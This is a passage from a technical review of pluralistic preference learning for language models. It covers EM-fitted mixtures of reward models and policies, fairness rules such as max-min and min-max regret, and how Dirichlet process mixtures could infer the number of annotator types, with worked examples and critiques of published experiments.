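Chakraborty and colleagues first prove how far a single reward model must misrepresent each type of annotator, since it averages their choices. Suppose 80% of annotators choose response A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.1. The overall rate is 0.74, which is off by 0.16 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. With two types, the error for type u is (1 − π_u)ε, where π_u is that type's share of annotators and ε is the difference between the two types' probabilities, here 0.8.

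The theorem extends this to the trained language model, or policy. It assumes that each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy trained on the averaged reward then falls short of the best policy for type u by at least

c (1 − π_u) ε / β²,

where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model and c depends mainly on the features. (The outline of the proof squares the error in the reward, so (1 − π_u)ε should probably be squared here too.) The loss is therefore greatest for small types with unusual preferences.

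Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but using several reward models does not remove the conflict between types. If two types of annotator want opposite things, any single policy must disappoint at least one of them, and the developer can only choose how much each type loses. Chakraborty and colleagues choose to maximize the reward of the worst-off type. After EM has produced the reward models, they repeatedly find the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and take a reinforcement learning step to raise that reward.

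In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max–min policy produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who followed one of two sets of instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the sizes of the two groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted their choices.

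| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even a 2:1 ratio reduced accuracy for the minority to about chance. With 30 training annotators from each group and K = 2, EM assigned every annotator to the correct group by the fourth round in all three datasets.

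Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the final policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. By the minority's standards, the max–min policy won 57% of the time on average over the three datasets, compared with 45% for a single-reward policy trained on a 10:1 split. But the max–min policy's reward models were fitted by EM to data from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the single-reward policy trained on a 1:1 split, which won 53% of the time. By the majority's standards, the max–min policy won 57% of the time and the 1:1 policy 55%. The max–min policy's advantage over a single-reward policy trained on balanced data is therefore small, and 50 prompts are too few to measure it precisely.

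Some evidence from real annotators suggests that small groups do worse under a single policy. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a Llama-1B model trained on two datasets of human preferences and grouped the annotators by education. The model tended to favour the chosen responses by a smaller margin for education groups with few annotators. Education is at best a rough guide to type, and the analysis did not look for hidden types.

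### Mixtures of policies and min–max regret

Chidambaram and colleagues apply EM to policies instead of reward models. Their method, EM-DPO, treats each policy as an implicit reward model, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. If p_k(y | x) is the probability that policy k gives response y to prompt x, and p_0 is the model before preference training, then

r_k(x, y) = β log(p_k(y | x) / p_0(y | x)),

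up to a constant for each prompt. Putting these rewards into L_jk gives the E-step. The M-step is ordinary DPO with each annotator's data weighted by q_jk. EM-DPO thus produces K language models and a probability for each annotator of belonging to each type.

A developer who offers all K models cannot tell which one suits a user who has never given preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore combine the models into one policy that minimizes the largest regret across types. A type's regret is its average reward under its own best policy minus its average reward under the combined policy.

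The regret rule solves a problem with the max–min rule. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the lowest average reward can depend on an arbitrary constant. Suppose policy A gives types 1 and 2 average rewards of 3 and 1, and policy B gives them 2 and 1.5. The max–min rule chooses B. Adding 2 to all of type 2's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the rule now chooses A. Regret doesn't change because the constant cancels. If A and B are the only options, the largest regret is 0.5 under A and 1 under B, so the regret rule chooses A whatever constant is added. The regret rule still depends on the scale of the rewards. Under a Bradley–Terry model, annotators who choose more consistently get larger reward differences, so their type can have more influence.

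To find the combined policy, Chidambaram and colleagues start with equal weights on the types. They train one policy on the weighted data, compute each type's regret, raise the weights of types with high regret, and repeat.

They tested the method on simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training annotators answered 32 opinion questions, with answers drawn at random from their country's poll results. The table shows how often the best available policy for each country ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one.

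| Country | One policy | K-means groups | EM-DPO | Countries known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 73.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 75.4% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

On average, EM-DPO was half a percentage point better than a single policy. Even knowing every annotator's country added only one point, so this dataset gives a grouping method little chance to improve accuracy. (The K-means groups came from clustering the text of the answers that annotators chose.)

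EM-DPO did much better on the average reward margin between chosen and rejected answers. For Pakistan, the margin was 1.62, compared with 1.19 for a single policy and 1.18 when the countries were known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM found hidden structure within the countries. That can't be right if the simulation worked as they describe, because an annotator's answers depended only on their country. More likely, five rounds of EM made the policies more confident without making them more accurate.

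The same simulation also makes types match countries more closely than they would in reality. Real Britons differ from one another in consistent ways, and someone's answer about religion helps predict their answer about politics. A mixture fitted to real respondents might group liberals from different countries together.

Combining the policies reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under a single policy to 1.73, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment described earlier. These regrets are for the types that EM found, so they measure the effect on real groups only if those types match the groups.

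### Types of comparison and types of prompt

The components of a mixture need not correspond to annotator types. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) also fits a mixture of policies by EM, but its E-step treats each comparison separately. In the three-comparison example, this would give type 1 a probability of 0.82 for comparison 1, 0.43 for comparison 2 and 0.70 for comparison 3. The method would in effect let the annotator change type between answers, and would lose the correlations that reveal stable types.

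Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO, the version with fixed shares, on film reviews written by GPT-2. The preferences came from three automatic scores, for sentiment, informativeness and grammar, and the mixture had three heads (small output layers on a shared network). Each head's average probability started at 1/3. After training, the heads' averages on their matching kinds of comparison were only 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Bohne and colleagues describe this as specialization, but the E-step had hardly separated the three kinds of comparison.

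The heads produced somewhat different reviews. One head scored 0.72 for sentiment, compared with 0.61 for ordinary DPO. The whole mixture scored better than ordinary DPO on sentiment and grammar but worse on informativeness. Keeping the shares fixed at 1/3 gave nearly the same results as learning them.

The other version, MoE-DPO, replaces the fixed shares with a gating network that computes them from the prompt. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that sends different inputs to different parts of a network. With one head meant for film reviews and one for book reviews, the sentiment score rose from 0.60 to 0.64 for films and from 0.65 to 0.73 for books. But Bohne and colleagues first trained the gate on prompts labelled as film or book, so the types were tasks known in advance. The gate can also take information about the user as input, which would bring the method closer to modelling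 people.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, develop this idea for reward models. They add K linear heads to a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and a small network called a router turns the prompt into weights w_k(x):

P(y beats y′ given x) = w_1(x) σ(r_1(x, y) − r_1(x, y′)) + … + w_K(x) σ(r_K(x, y) − r_K(x, y′)).

This formula does not identify the annotator, so two people who send the same prompt get the same weights, and one person can get different weights for a poem request and a code request. A component therefore represents what people want in a certain context. Shen and colleagues fit the mixture by gradient descent on its likelihood, without separate E- and M-steps.

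They trained it on two datasets that rate responses on several dimensions. They turned the ratings for each dimension into comparisons, then pooled the comparisons without labelling them by dimension. On the RPR dataset, which has nine dimensions, a single reward model predicted preferences about scientific rigour correctly only 33% of the time, worse than guessing, because other dimensions often favoured the opposite response. The mixture's heads separated the conflicting dimensions. One head was right on 100% of the comparisons about clarity and 33% of those about creativity, while another was right on 9% and 86% respectively.

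Choosing the best head for each dimension gave an average accuracy of 92% on RPR. That figure is optimistic, because Shen and colleagues picked the heads using the test results. It was also only about 5 percentage points better than a mixture with fixed shares, so most of the improvement came from having several heads rather than from making their weights depend on the prompt.

To choose among the heads in practice, the router needs to know what the user wants. Shen and colleagues therefore add a sentence of context to the prompt, such as a request for a technically accurate explanation, and retrain the router on 50 labelled comparisons for each dimension. The training targets are

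new w_k ∝ w_k × (probability of the choice under head k)^(1/τ).

With τ = 1, this is the E-step for a single comparison. They set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the assignment almost hard. If two heads with equal weights give the choice probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69, τ = 0.001 favours the first head by more than a million to one.

| Training data | Test data | One reward model | Fixed shares | MiCRo with context |
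|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

MiCRo had the best average in every row, although it had the additional labelled comparisons. It beat a single reward model by only about one point after training on preference-700K, the largest dataset.

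Shen and colleagues also prove that a single reward model has an unavoidable error when the population is a mixture. The proof compares the single model's error with that of a predictor given the type that produced each answer. If two equally common types choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best prediction without knowing the type is 0.5, and a mixture given only the prompt must also predict 0.5. The theorem therefore shows the value of knowing the annotator's type or intentions, and adding reward models does not by itself provide that knowledge.

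### Real annotators

The main tests of these four methods used constructed groups, simulated people or ratings relabelled as separate preferences. These tests can show that a method recovers distinct types when they exist, but not that real annotators fall into such types.

Researchers have used EM with real annotators to estimate how reliable each one is. *RE-PO* (2025) used EM-style updates to estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 identified annotators in MultiPref, a preference dataset. Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4% with RE-PO. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses EM to infer one true preference for each comparison and a table of errors for each annotator.

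Like WAND's indicator, both methods can misclassify a minority with different values as unreliable annotators. This may be worse than ignoring the minority. If a reliability model allows reliabilities below one half and estimates that an annotator is right only 10% of the time, it will count that annotator's vote for A as evidence that B is better.

MultiPref identifies its annotators, so researchers could fit a mixture of types to the same data. Comparing the two models on held-out answers would help show whether the annotators differ more in reliability or in opinion.

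Studies of subjective labelling have grouped real annotators, though not by EM. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used K-means and tried every number of groups from 2 to 20. For 348 English-language annotators, three groups gave the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Members of these groups labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist on average. For the Spanish-language annotators, two groups scored best, but the study used three. With two, one group would have included people who labelled anywhere from 7% to 89% of the texts as sexist. Using three was reasonable, but it means the number of groups reflected the researchers' needs as well as the data.

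*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sets the number of groups to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item, so that every item can have a label from each group. Under this rule, hiring more annotators per item can increase the number of groups even if people's opinions stay the same.

### Choosing K, and choosing it wrongly

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use EM to group users who label a robot's movements as good or bad, and then train one policy for each group. They think the deployer should choose K, the number of groups. A maker of medical exoskeletons, for example, has to validate every policy before releasing it, so it may be able to release only a few.

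| Method | What receives a type | K | How the researchers set K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Annotator | 2 | To match two constructed groups |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Annotator | 4 | By validation, for data with four and three constructed groups |
| Bohne and colleagues | Comparison | 3 and 2 | To match three scores and two tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | Comparison, with weights set by the prompt | 10 and 5 | As a setting, for data with nine and five dimensions |
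| Kim and colleagues | User | 2, 3 and 5 | By how many policies a deployer could manage |

Chidambaram and colleagues tested several values of K using validation data from each constructed group. Accuracy showed no trend with K, but the reward margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, so they used four types in both experiments. This was the correct number for the country data, but the personality data had three types. Choosing K this way requires a validation set with extensive answers from a varied group of users, and a developer who does not know the types can't be sure that such a set covers them.

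Shen and colleagues found that setting K too low does more harm than setting it too high. On RPR, accuracy suffered with one or five heads and then stayed about the same as they added more, because the router gave redundant heads little weight. But a large K made the router harder to train, and it needed more labelled comparisons to use the extra heads well. They suggest merging heads after fitting if their predictions on held-out data are highly correlated, though the analyst still has to decide how high the correlation must be.

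Kim and colleagues simulated thirty users, each with their own weights on three features of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency. Computed from the users' true weights, the average silhouette score was 0.64 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five, so two groups were the best separated. But three or five policies generally satisfied the users better than two. A deployer may therefore have good reason to use more types than clustering scores alone would justify.

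This suggests that an error in K matters less when the types are only a means of serving people better than when a developer reports them as groups that exist in the population or gives each type equal protection under a max–min rule. Under a max–min rule, a spurious type made up of a few erratic annotators could determine what everyone else receives.

### Local optima and empty types

EM-DPO is an extreme case of EM's dependence on its starting point because it begins with K identical copies of one language model. If the shares were also equal, the E-step would give each annotator probability 1/K for every type. The M-step would then train all the copies on the same weighted data, and they could stay identical forever. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by making the first assignment with K-means, and they suggest demographic information or a language model's judgments as alternatives.

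Large networks can make a poor initialization harder to correct, because the E-step scores each type's model on the same comparisons that trained it. Suppose the model for an annotator's current type has memorized their thirty answers and gives each a probability of 0.95, while another type's model gives each 0.5. The E-step then favours the current type by more than 100 million to one, even if the other model would predict the annotator's future answers better. Training only small heads, as Shen and colleagues do, limits memorization. Kim and colleagues likewise learn a representation of movements without preference labels, freeze it, and train only the part that turns it into a reward. Computing the E-step on comparisons left out of training would be a more direct remedy.

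Pooling people during training seems to work better than clustering separate estimates of what each person wants. When Kim and colleagues divided users into five groups based on 50 labels each, their EM method had a silhouette score of 0.54. The best alternative, which estimated each user's weights and then applied K-means, scored 0.27, even though it had access to the true features.

Another problem arises when a type loses most of its members. Its model then trains on very little data and may fit nobody well, so the type loses still more members. Kim and colleagues assign each user to one type but train every type's model on all users. A user has weight 1 in the model of their own type and a small weight ν in the others. With 30 users and ν = 0.1, the outsiders have a total weight of 1.5 against the members' 15 in a type with 15 members, and 2.8 against 2 in a type with two. The model of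 a very small type therefore stays close to the population average, much as small types stay close to the common root in the Plackett–Luce mixture of Caron and colleagues.

In all four simulated environments, the leak raised average satisfaction by 1% to 7% compared with ordinary hard assignment, and raised the satisfaction of the least satisfied 30% of users by 2% to 32%. Kim and colleagues also prove that, like ordinary EM, their algorithm never worsens its objective from one round to the next, provided the shares stay fixed.

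Other methods add penalties to the loss to discourage empty types. Shen and colleagues penalize routers that give most of the weight to a few heads. Bohne and colleagues propose a similar penalty that starts strong and weakens during training, and another that encourages confident assignments towards the end. Such penalties can prevent a useful type from disappearing by accident. But a type may also empty because the data do not support it, and a penalty that keeps it in use makes it harder to notice that K is too large.

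The probabilities from the E-step do not include this uncertainty. A value of q_jk = 0.97 is calculated as if K were correct and the K reward models were exactly right. It does not reflect whether another starting point or another K would group the annotator with different people. Running EM several times can reveal unstable assignments, but it does not give a probability for each K, and it is slow. Chidambaram and colleagues report about 15 minutes for a DPO run on eight H100 processors, so five rounds with four separately trained policies would take about five hours, and trying every K from 2 to 6 would take about 25 hours.

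## How an infinite mixture could be fitted to reward models, and what it would add

An infinite mixture would infer the number of annotator types together with their rewards, so developers would not have to repeat training for every candidate K. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published method that puts a Dirichlet process prior on annotator types in reward learning for language models. However, most parts of such a method already exist, some in studies of shoppers and motorists.

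### The nearest existing work

The closest method, CODuel, chooses answer styles for a chatbot. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a tutoring system whose users arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the user picks one. Each user has seven hidden preference weights, one for each style and one for a computed score of how well the style suits the question. The choices follow a Bradley–Terry model.

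After n users, CODuel's prior for the next user's weights is a mixture of normal distributions:

λ Normal(0, vI) + (1 − λ) [π_1 Normal(μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_J Normal(μ_J, Σ_J)].

The J learned components describe recurring patterns of preference, and the broad component centred on zero covers users unlike any seen so far. Its weight λ is at least α/(α + n), the probability of a new type after n users under the Chinese restaurant rule. Puech and colleagues set α to 20, so this minimum is 0.67 after 10 users and 0.05 after 350. After each session, CODuel refits the mixture with EM-style updates. It adds a component when the broad one explains a user better than any learned one, and removes components with little support.

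CODuel therefore uses one formula from the Dirichlet process but has no posterior distribution over groupings. Its components are also looser than types, since users in the same component have similar but not identical weights.

Language models simulated the students in the tests. Puech and colleagues measured how far the two displayed answers fell short of the best available one, not counting the loss that comes from having to show two different answers. CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the loss from choosing styles at random, while a version that learned about each student separately removed 27% to 30%.

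But a single normal distribution with a learned covariance did as well as the mixture, even though the data contained distinct types: the 300 simulated students were drawn from only eight written profiles. Allowing for variation between students did matter, since the loss rose by 16% when Puech and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single tight type.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, do use a Dirichlet process prior, cut off at five components, but mainly to study the choices that language models make. They asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks, which covered jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Component k has a log-worth u_ki for each item and a share a_k of coin-flips:

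P(i beats j) = a_k/2 + (1 − a_k) σ(u_ki − u_kj).

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Chawla and colleagues also fitted it to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three components, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favours sparing children and pregnant women, and the second largest favours sparing doctors and executives.

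Like Mix-DPO, the model draws a new component for every comparison, so one person's answers can come from all three components, and a 26% share does not mean that 26% of people would spare the executives. Some components also have nothing to do with values. In one language model's answers about city populations, two components rank Denver third among the 50 cities and another ranks it 41st. The limit of five components may also have affected the results. For one language model, the effective number of components on the moral dilemmas was 4.89, almost the maximum, and Chawla and colleagues report that their method recovers five components less well than four in simulated data.

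*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) takes a different Bayesian approach. It places priors on hidden factors that describe each response, to stop the reward model from relying on superficial cues such as length. It uses one reward function for all annotators, so it represents uncertainty about responses but not about groups of people.

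Outside language modelling, several researchers have combined a Dirichlet process with preferences that depend on features. In *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice*, Krueger, Vij and Rashidi (2018) applied such a mixture to motorists' route choices. It predicted held-out choices better than a finite mixture and better than models in which tastes follow a standard continuous distribution. They cite four earlier models of this kind, all from research on consumer behaviour. They fitted their model by EM after truncating the stick-breaking construction, so EM does not require fixing the number of types in the usual way. With α = 1, keeping only the first twenty pieces of the stick leaves out about a millionth of the population on average.

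In *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues give each community of users its own flexible utility function. Their method was about as accurate as earlier ones that modelled users individually, but faster, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of users rather than the cube of that number.

### A reward vector for each type

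Since language-model responses rarely recur, each type needs a reward function instead of a worth for every item. Suppose the developer freezes the network that turns the prompt and response into a list of features, h(x, y), and gives each type its own final layer, a vector β_k:

r_k(x, y) = β_k · h(x, y).

If z is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, a member of type k makes that choice with probability σ(β_k · z). *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same linear form for the rewards of individual people. The infinite mixture adds a prior over the vectors:

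G ~ Dirichlet process(α, G0), with G0 = Normal(μ0, Σ0)
each annotator's vector ~ G.

Annotators who draw the same vector form a type. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2007), in *Multi-Task Learning for Classification with Dirichlet Process Priors*, used a Dirichlet process in the same way to group similar logistic regression problems. Here each annotator supplies one such problem.

The number of features should be small. A type with 30 members who each answer 32 comparisons supplies 960 answers, too few to determine the 4,096 weights of a final layer in LLaMA 7B. One solution is to learn a few dozen reward functions from everybody's answers and use their scores as the features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user by a weighted sum of such base rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a few comparisons can determine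 a new annotator's short list of weights. A Dirichlet process over these weights would turn either method into an infinite mixture.

The shared features should come from training that keeps track of which annotator gave each answer. If half of the annotators prefer formal responses and half prefer casual ones, training a single reward model on all their answers does not push it to measure formality. After the developer freezes that network, no choice of β_k can recover a feature missing from it.

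### Fitting the mixture

The sampler again needs the average probability of an annotator's answers under a new type. The formula for complete rankings no longer applies because it requires a prior that treats all items alike, whereas the prior on β gives similar rewards to responses with similar features.

WAND's sampler offers a way round this by drawing a few candidate types from G0. The vectors of existing types need a different method, because no standard prior gives a standard posterior when combined with the logistic function σ. Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which Polson, Scott and Windle introduced in 2013, adds one unknown ω for each comparison, much as the race between items added waiting times to the Plackett–Luce model. Given the ω's, β_k has a normal distribution.

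One sweep has four steps:

1. Take each annotator in turn out of their type and draw c candidate vectors from G0. Give each existing type a weight equal to its number of remaining members times the product of σ(β_k · z) over the annotator's comparisons. Give each candidate α/c times the same product, computed with its own vector. Assign the annotator to one of these types with probability proportional to its weight.
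2. For each comparison, draw ω from the Pólya–Gamma distribution PG(1, β_k · z), where k is the annotator's type.
3. Redraw each occupied type's vector from Normal(Va, V), where V^(−1) = Σ0^(−1) + the sum of ω z zᵀ, and a = Σ0^(−1) μ0 + half the sum of z. Both sums run over the comparisons of the type's members.
4. Redraw α.

As an example of step 3, suppose there is one feature with a standard normal prior on its weight, and a type has five comparisons, with the chosen response scoring 1 higher on that feature in each. If every ω is 0.2, V^(−1) is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 and a is 2.5. The new weight then has mean 1.25 and variance 0.5.

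Random candidates work poorly when there are many features. If predicting an annotator's answers well requires the right sign on all ten of the features they depend on, only about one candidate in a thousand will qualify. The sampler may then fail to open a type that the data support. Once the ω's are fixed, however, the average over G0 has an exact formula, and the sampler can instead draw the new type's vector to suit the annotator. But the ω's reflect the annotator's current type, which slows movement between types.

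Fitting the mixture takes little computation because the large network runs only once, to compute the features. With 1,500 annotators, 32 comparisons each, ten types and 100 features, each sweep takes about 48 million multiplications to reassign the annotators (48,000 comparisons × 10 types × 100 features) and about 480 million to redraw the vectors (48,000 × 100²). Ten thousand sweeps would be practical on an ordinary computer. With 4,096 features, a sweep would take about a trillion multiplications, which is feasible on a graphics processor.

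The sampler may still need many sweeps. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, put a Dirichlet process over linear reward vectors for agents moving around a 10 × 10 grid. They simulated ten paths from each of two types of agent. In test runs of 300 sweeps, the sampler found three or four types at every α from 1 to 10. In the main run of 500 sweeps, with α = 5, it found the two types and grouped every path correctly.

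Spreading the work across processors caused a different error. Each processor updated its own copy of every type's vector, and the program treated copies that had drifted apart as separate types. With 16 processors, it reported 16 to 18 types. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest dividing only the assignments among the processors and redrawing all the vectors in one place.

### A newcomer with five answers

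Suppose the mixture has one type with 60 annotators and another with 30, and α = 1. A new annotator gives five answers, each with probability 0.2 under the first type and 0.3 under the second. Assume for now that the five answers together have probability 1/32 under a new type.

| Type | Members, or α | Probability of the answers | Weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 | 0.0192 | 0.16 |
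| Second | 30 | 0.3⁵ = 0.00243 | 0.0729 | 0.59 |
| New | 1 | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 0.0313 | 0.25 |

The newcomer probably belongs to the second type, although neither existing type predicts their answers well. Before they answered anything, the probability that they belonged to a new type was 1/91, or about 0.01.

The 1/32 comes from giving each of the five answers a probability of 1/2 under a new type and treating the answers as independent. The probability of 1/2 is correct if G0 is centred on zero, since β and −β are then equally likely. Independence is much less plausible, because the same vector determines all five answers. If the weights are independent with equal variance, the answers are independent only when the five comparisons involve unrelated combinations of features.

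Suppose instead that the responses in every pair differ only in length, and the newcomer always chose the longer one. If a new type is equally likely to have any probability p of choosing the longer response, each answer still has an average probability of 1/2. But all five together have an average probability of 1/6 (the average of p⁵), more than five times 1/32. The probability that the newcomer starts a new type rises from 0.25 to 0.64. If the newcomer had chosen the longer response three times and the shorter one twice, those answers would have an average probability of only 1/60.

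The centre of G0 also matters. People agree about many responses, so centring G0 on the average annotator would be reasonable. In this example, a new type very close to that average would give each answer a probability of about 0.23, and the probability of a new type would fall below 0.01. Reasonable choices of G0 can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same five answers. A developer should learn μ0 and Σ0 from the data and check whether the small types remain when these parameters change.

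### Would the promised gains appear?

An infinite mixture should keep small groups that BIC would exclude from a finite one, as with the college applications. With 100 features and 1,500 annotators, BIC favors adding a type only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least about 101 × ½ log(1,500) ≈ 370. Ten annotators with 32 answers each can raise it by at most 222, so they would never get their own type.

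The infinite mixture has no fixed penalty for each weight. If the pairs differ only in length and all ten people always choose the longer response, their 320 answers have an average probability of 1/321 under a new type with the same prior on p, compared with 2^(−320) under types that predict at chance. This large difference makes the group easy to find. The small penalty for adding a type is also why infinite mixtures can produce surplus types.

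Evidence from real annotators of language models is scarce. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) trained models on PRISM, a large collection of human preferences labelled by user. All the personalized versions won more than 60% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the best version described users with 10 or 100 shared clusters. Sharing information between users evidently helps on real data. But the paper fixed the number of clusters and presents them as a compact approximation to individual preferences, so its results do not show that small, distinct groups exist.

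The evidence is similar for adding new types as data arrive. Compared with learning each student separately, CODuel reduced loss by 14% to 16% for the first quarter of the students and by 27% to 31% for the last quarter, so it improved as it saw more people. But a single normal distribution worked equally well, so the improvement probably came from learning how preferences vary rather than from adding types. Puech and colleagues found larger gains in simulations where users formed a few discrete types than in those where preferences varied continuously, so whether adding types helps may depend on how real people's preferences are distributed.

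Methods without a Dirichlet process can also handle an unknown number of groups. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) groups users from their pairwise choices as they use a system. In the tutoring tests, its method removed 22% to 38% of the random loss, less than CODuel did. However, it was designed for returning users, and each student came only once.

Pooling can also do harm when users have little in common. CODuel therefore uses what it has learned from other users only if this has improved its predictions of past choices. When Puech and colleagues simulated users with no shared structure, CODuel without this safeguard had a 13% higher loss than learning each user separately. A Dirichlet process mixture has some protection because it can assign an unusual annotator to a new type, but it will often assign a newcomer with few answers to a large type that does not suit them.

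In the worked example, a system could weight the reward functions by the posterior membership probabilities of 0.16, 0.59 and 0.25, or ask the newcomer another question. EM also gives membership probabilities, but the infinite mixture would average over different groupings and reward vectors too. CODuel tested one use of uncertainty about membership by sometimes choosing pairs whose outcome would help to identify the student's component. This reduced the loss by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two answers that looked best, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

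The model needs an addition, such as WAND's indicator, to identify careless annotators. If one annotator in ten answers at random, the newcomer in the table has a 0.72 probability of being careless, and the probability of a new type falls from 0.25 to 0.07. Random answering and a new type both give the five answers a probability of 1/32, but the prior odds favour random answering by about 10 to 1.

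More answers help only if they follow a pattern. If the newcomer chose the longer response in all of 20 pairs that differed only in length, a new type would be about 5,000 times as probable as carelessness. An annotator whose unusual values involve many features would need to answer far more questions.

Developers can also model careless annotators without types, by using the reliabilities that Liu and colleagues describe. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets these reliabilities vary with the context. If carelessness is the main concern, this approach is simpler than an infinite mixture.

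### What the types are for

A developer who will release one model for everybody may not need to know the types. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that such a model should maximize the average reward across the population. If a rule combines the types' rewards for a response into one score, adding a constant to all of one type's rewards should not change how the rule ranks responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which rules out the max–min rule. They weight everyone equally because any other choice would need special justification.

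The theorem does not show that the average is fair, since a large majority can still outweigh a small minority. It also covers only rules that score each response from the rewards for that response alone. It therefore does not exclude the min–max regret rule of Chidambaram and colleagues, which also uses each type's reward under its own best policy.

Ordinary preference training does not maximize the average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability of beating an alternative drawn at random from those in the dataset. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on what else the dataset contains. The earlier example in which 60% of people prefer A and 40% more strongly prefer B shows this once a third response, C, is added:

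| Type | Share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 40% | −4 | 0 | −2 |

As before, A beats B in 54% of comparisons, so A ranks first if the dataset contains only A and B. A beats C in 65% of comparisons, and B beats C in 94%. If half of the alternatives are C and the rest are split between A and B, the Borda counts are 0.58 for A and 0.71 for B, so B ranks first. B has the higher average reward in both cases.

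Learning the average reward requires linked answers. Shirali and colleagues show that a second answer from each annotator allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type labels every comparison, a modified DPO learns the correct policy, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no such direct method can also use the comparisons on which types disagree and keep this guarantee. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which a mixture would provide.

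With linear rewards, the average is easy to compute from the fitted mixture:

average reward = (π_1 β_1 + π_2 β_2 + …) · h(x, y).

Splitting a type into two with the same vector leaves this sum unchanged, so the average does not depend on the number of types. A developer could also average individual annotators' vectors without forming types. The possible gain also looks modest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports an experiment with three simulated types, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Using labels from every type raised agreement with the average reward by 4.3 percentage points, to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for the trained policy.

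Types matter more when users can receive different models. A newcomer's first few answers may identify a type long before they could determine an individual reward function. But the tutoring results suggest that a single normal distribution over individual vectors may serve newcomers equally well. The strongest reason to personalize by type may be that a developer can test only a limited number of models before release.

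Fairness rules that protect the worst-off group require a list of groups, and an infinite mixture may produce types with only one or two members. A developer could instead compute each annotator's regret in every posterior draw, using the vector of their type in that draw. They could then average each annotator's regret over the draws and try to reduce it for the worst-off 5% of annotators. Splitting a type would have little effect on the regret measured this way. To save compute, the developer could measure regret against the best of a fixed set of sampled responses for each prompt, instead of training a new policy for every type.

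An audit may be the best use for an infinite mixture, because it requires no additional language models. The auditor would score a released model's responses with each type's reward function and look for groups that the model serves poorly, including groups too small for a finite mixture to keep. Before reporting such a group, the auditor should fit the mixture to half of each annotator's answers and check that the types predict the other half better than a single normal distribution over individual vectors does.

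## Why alignment work has mostly used a fixed number of types, or none

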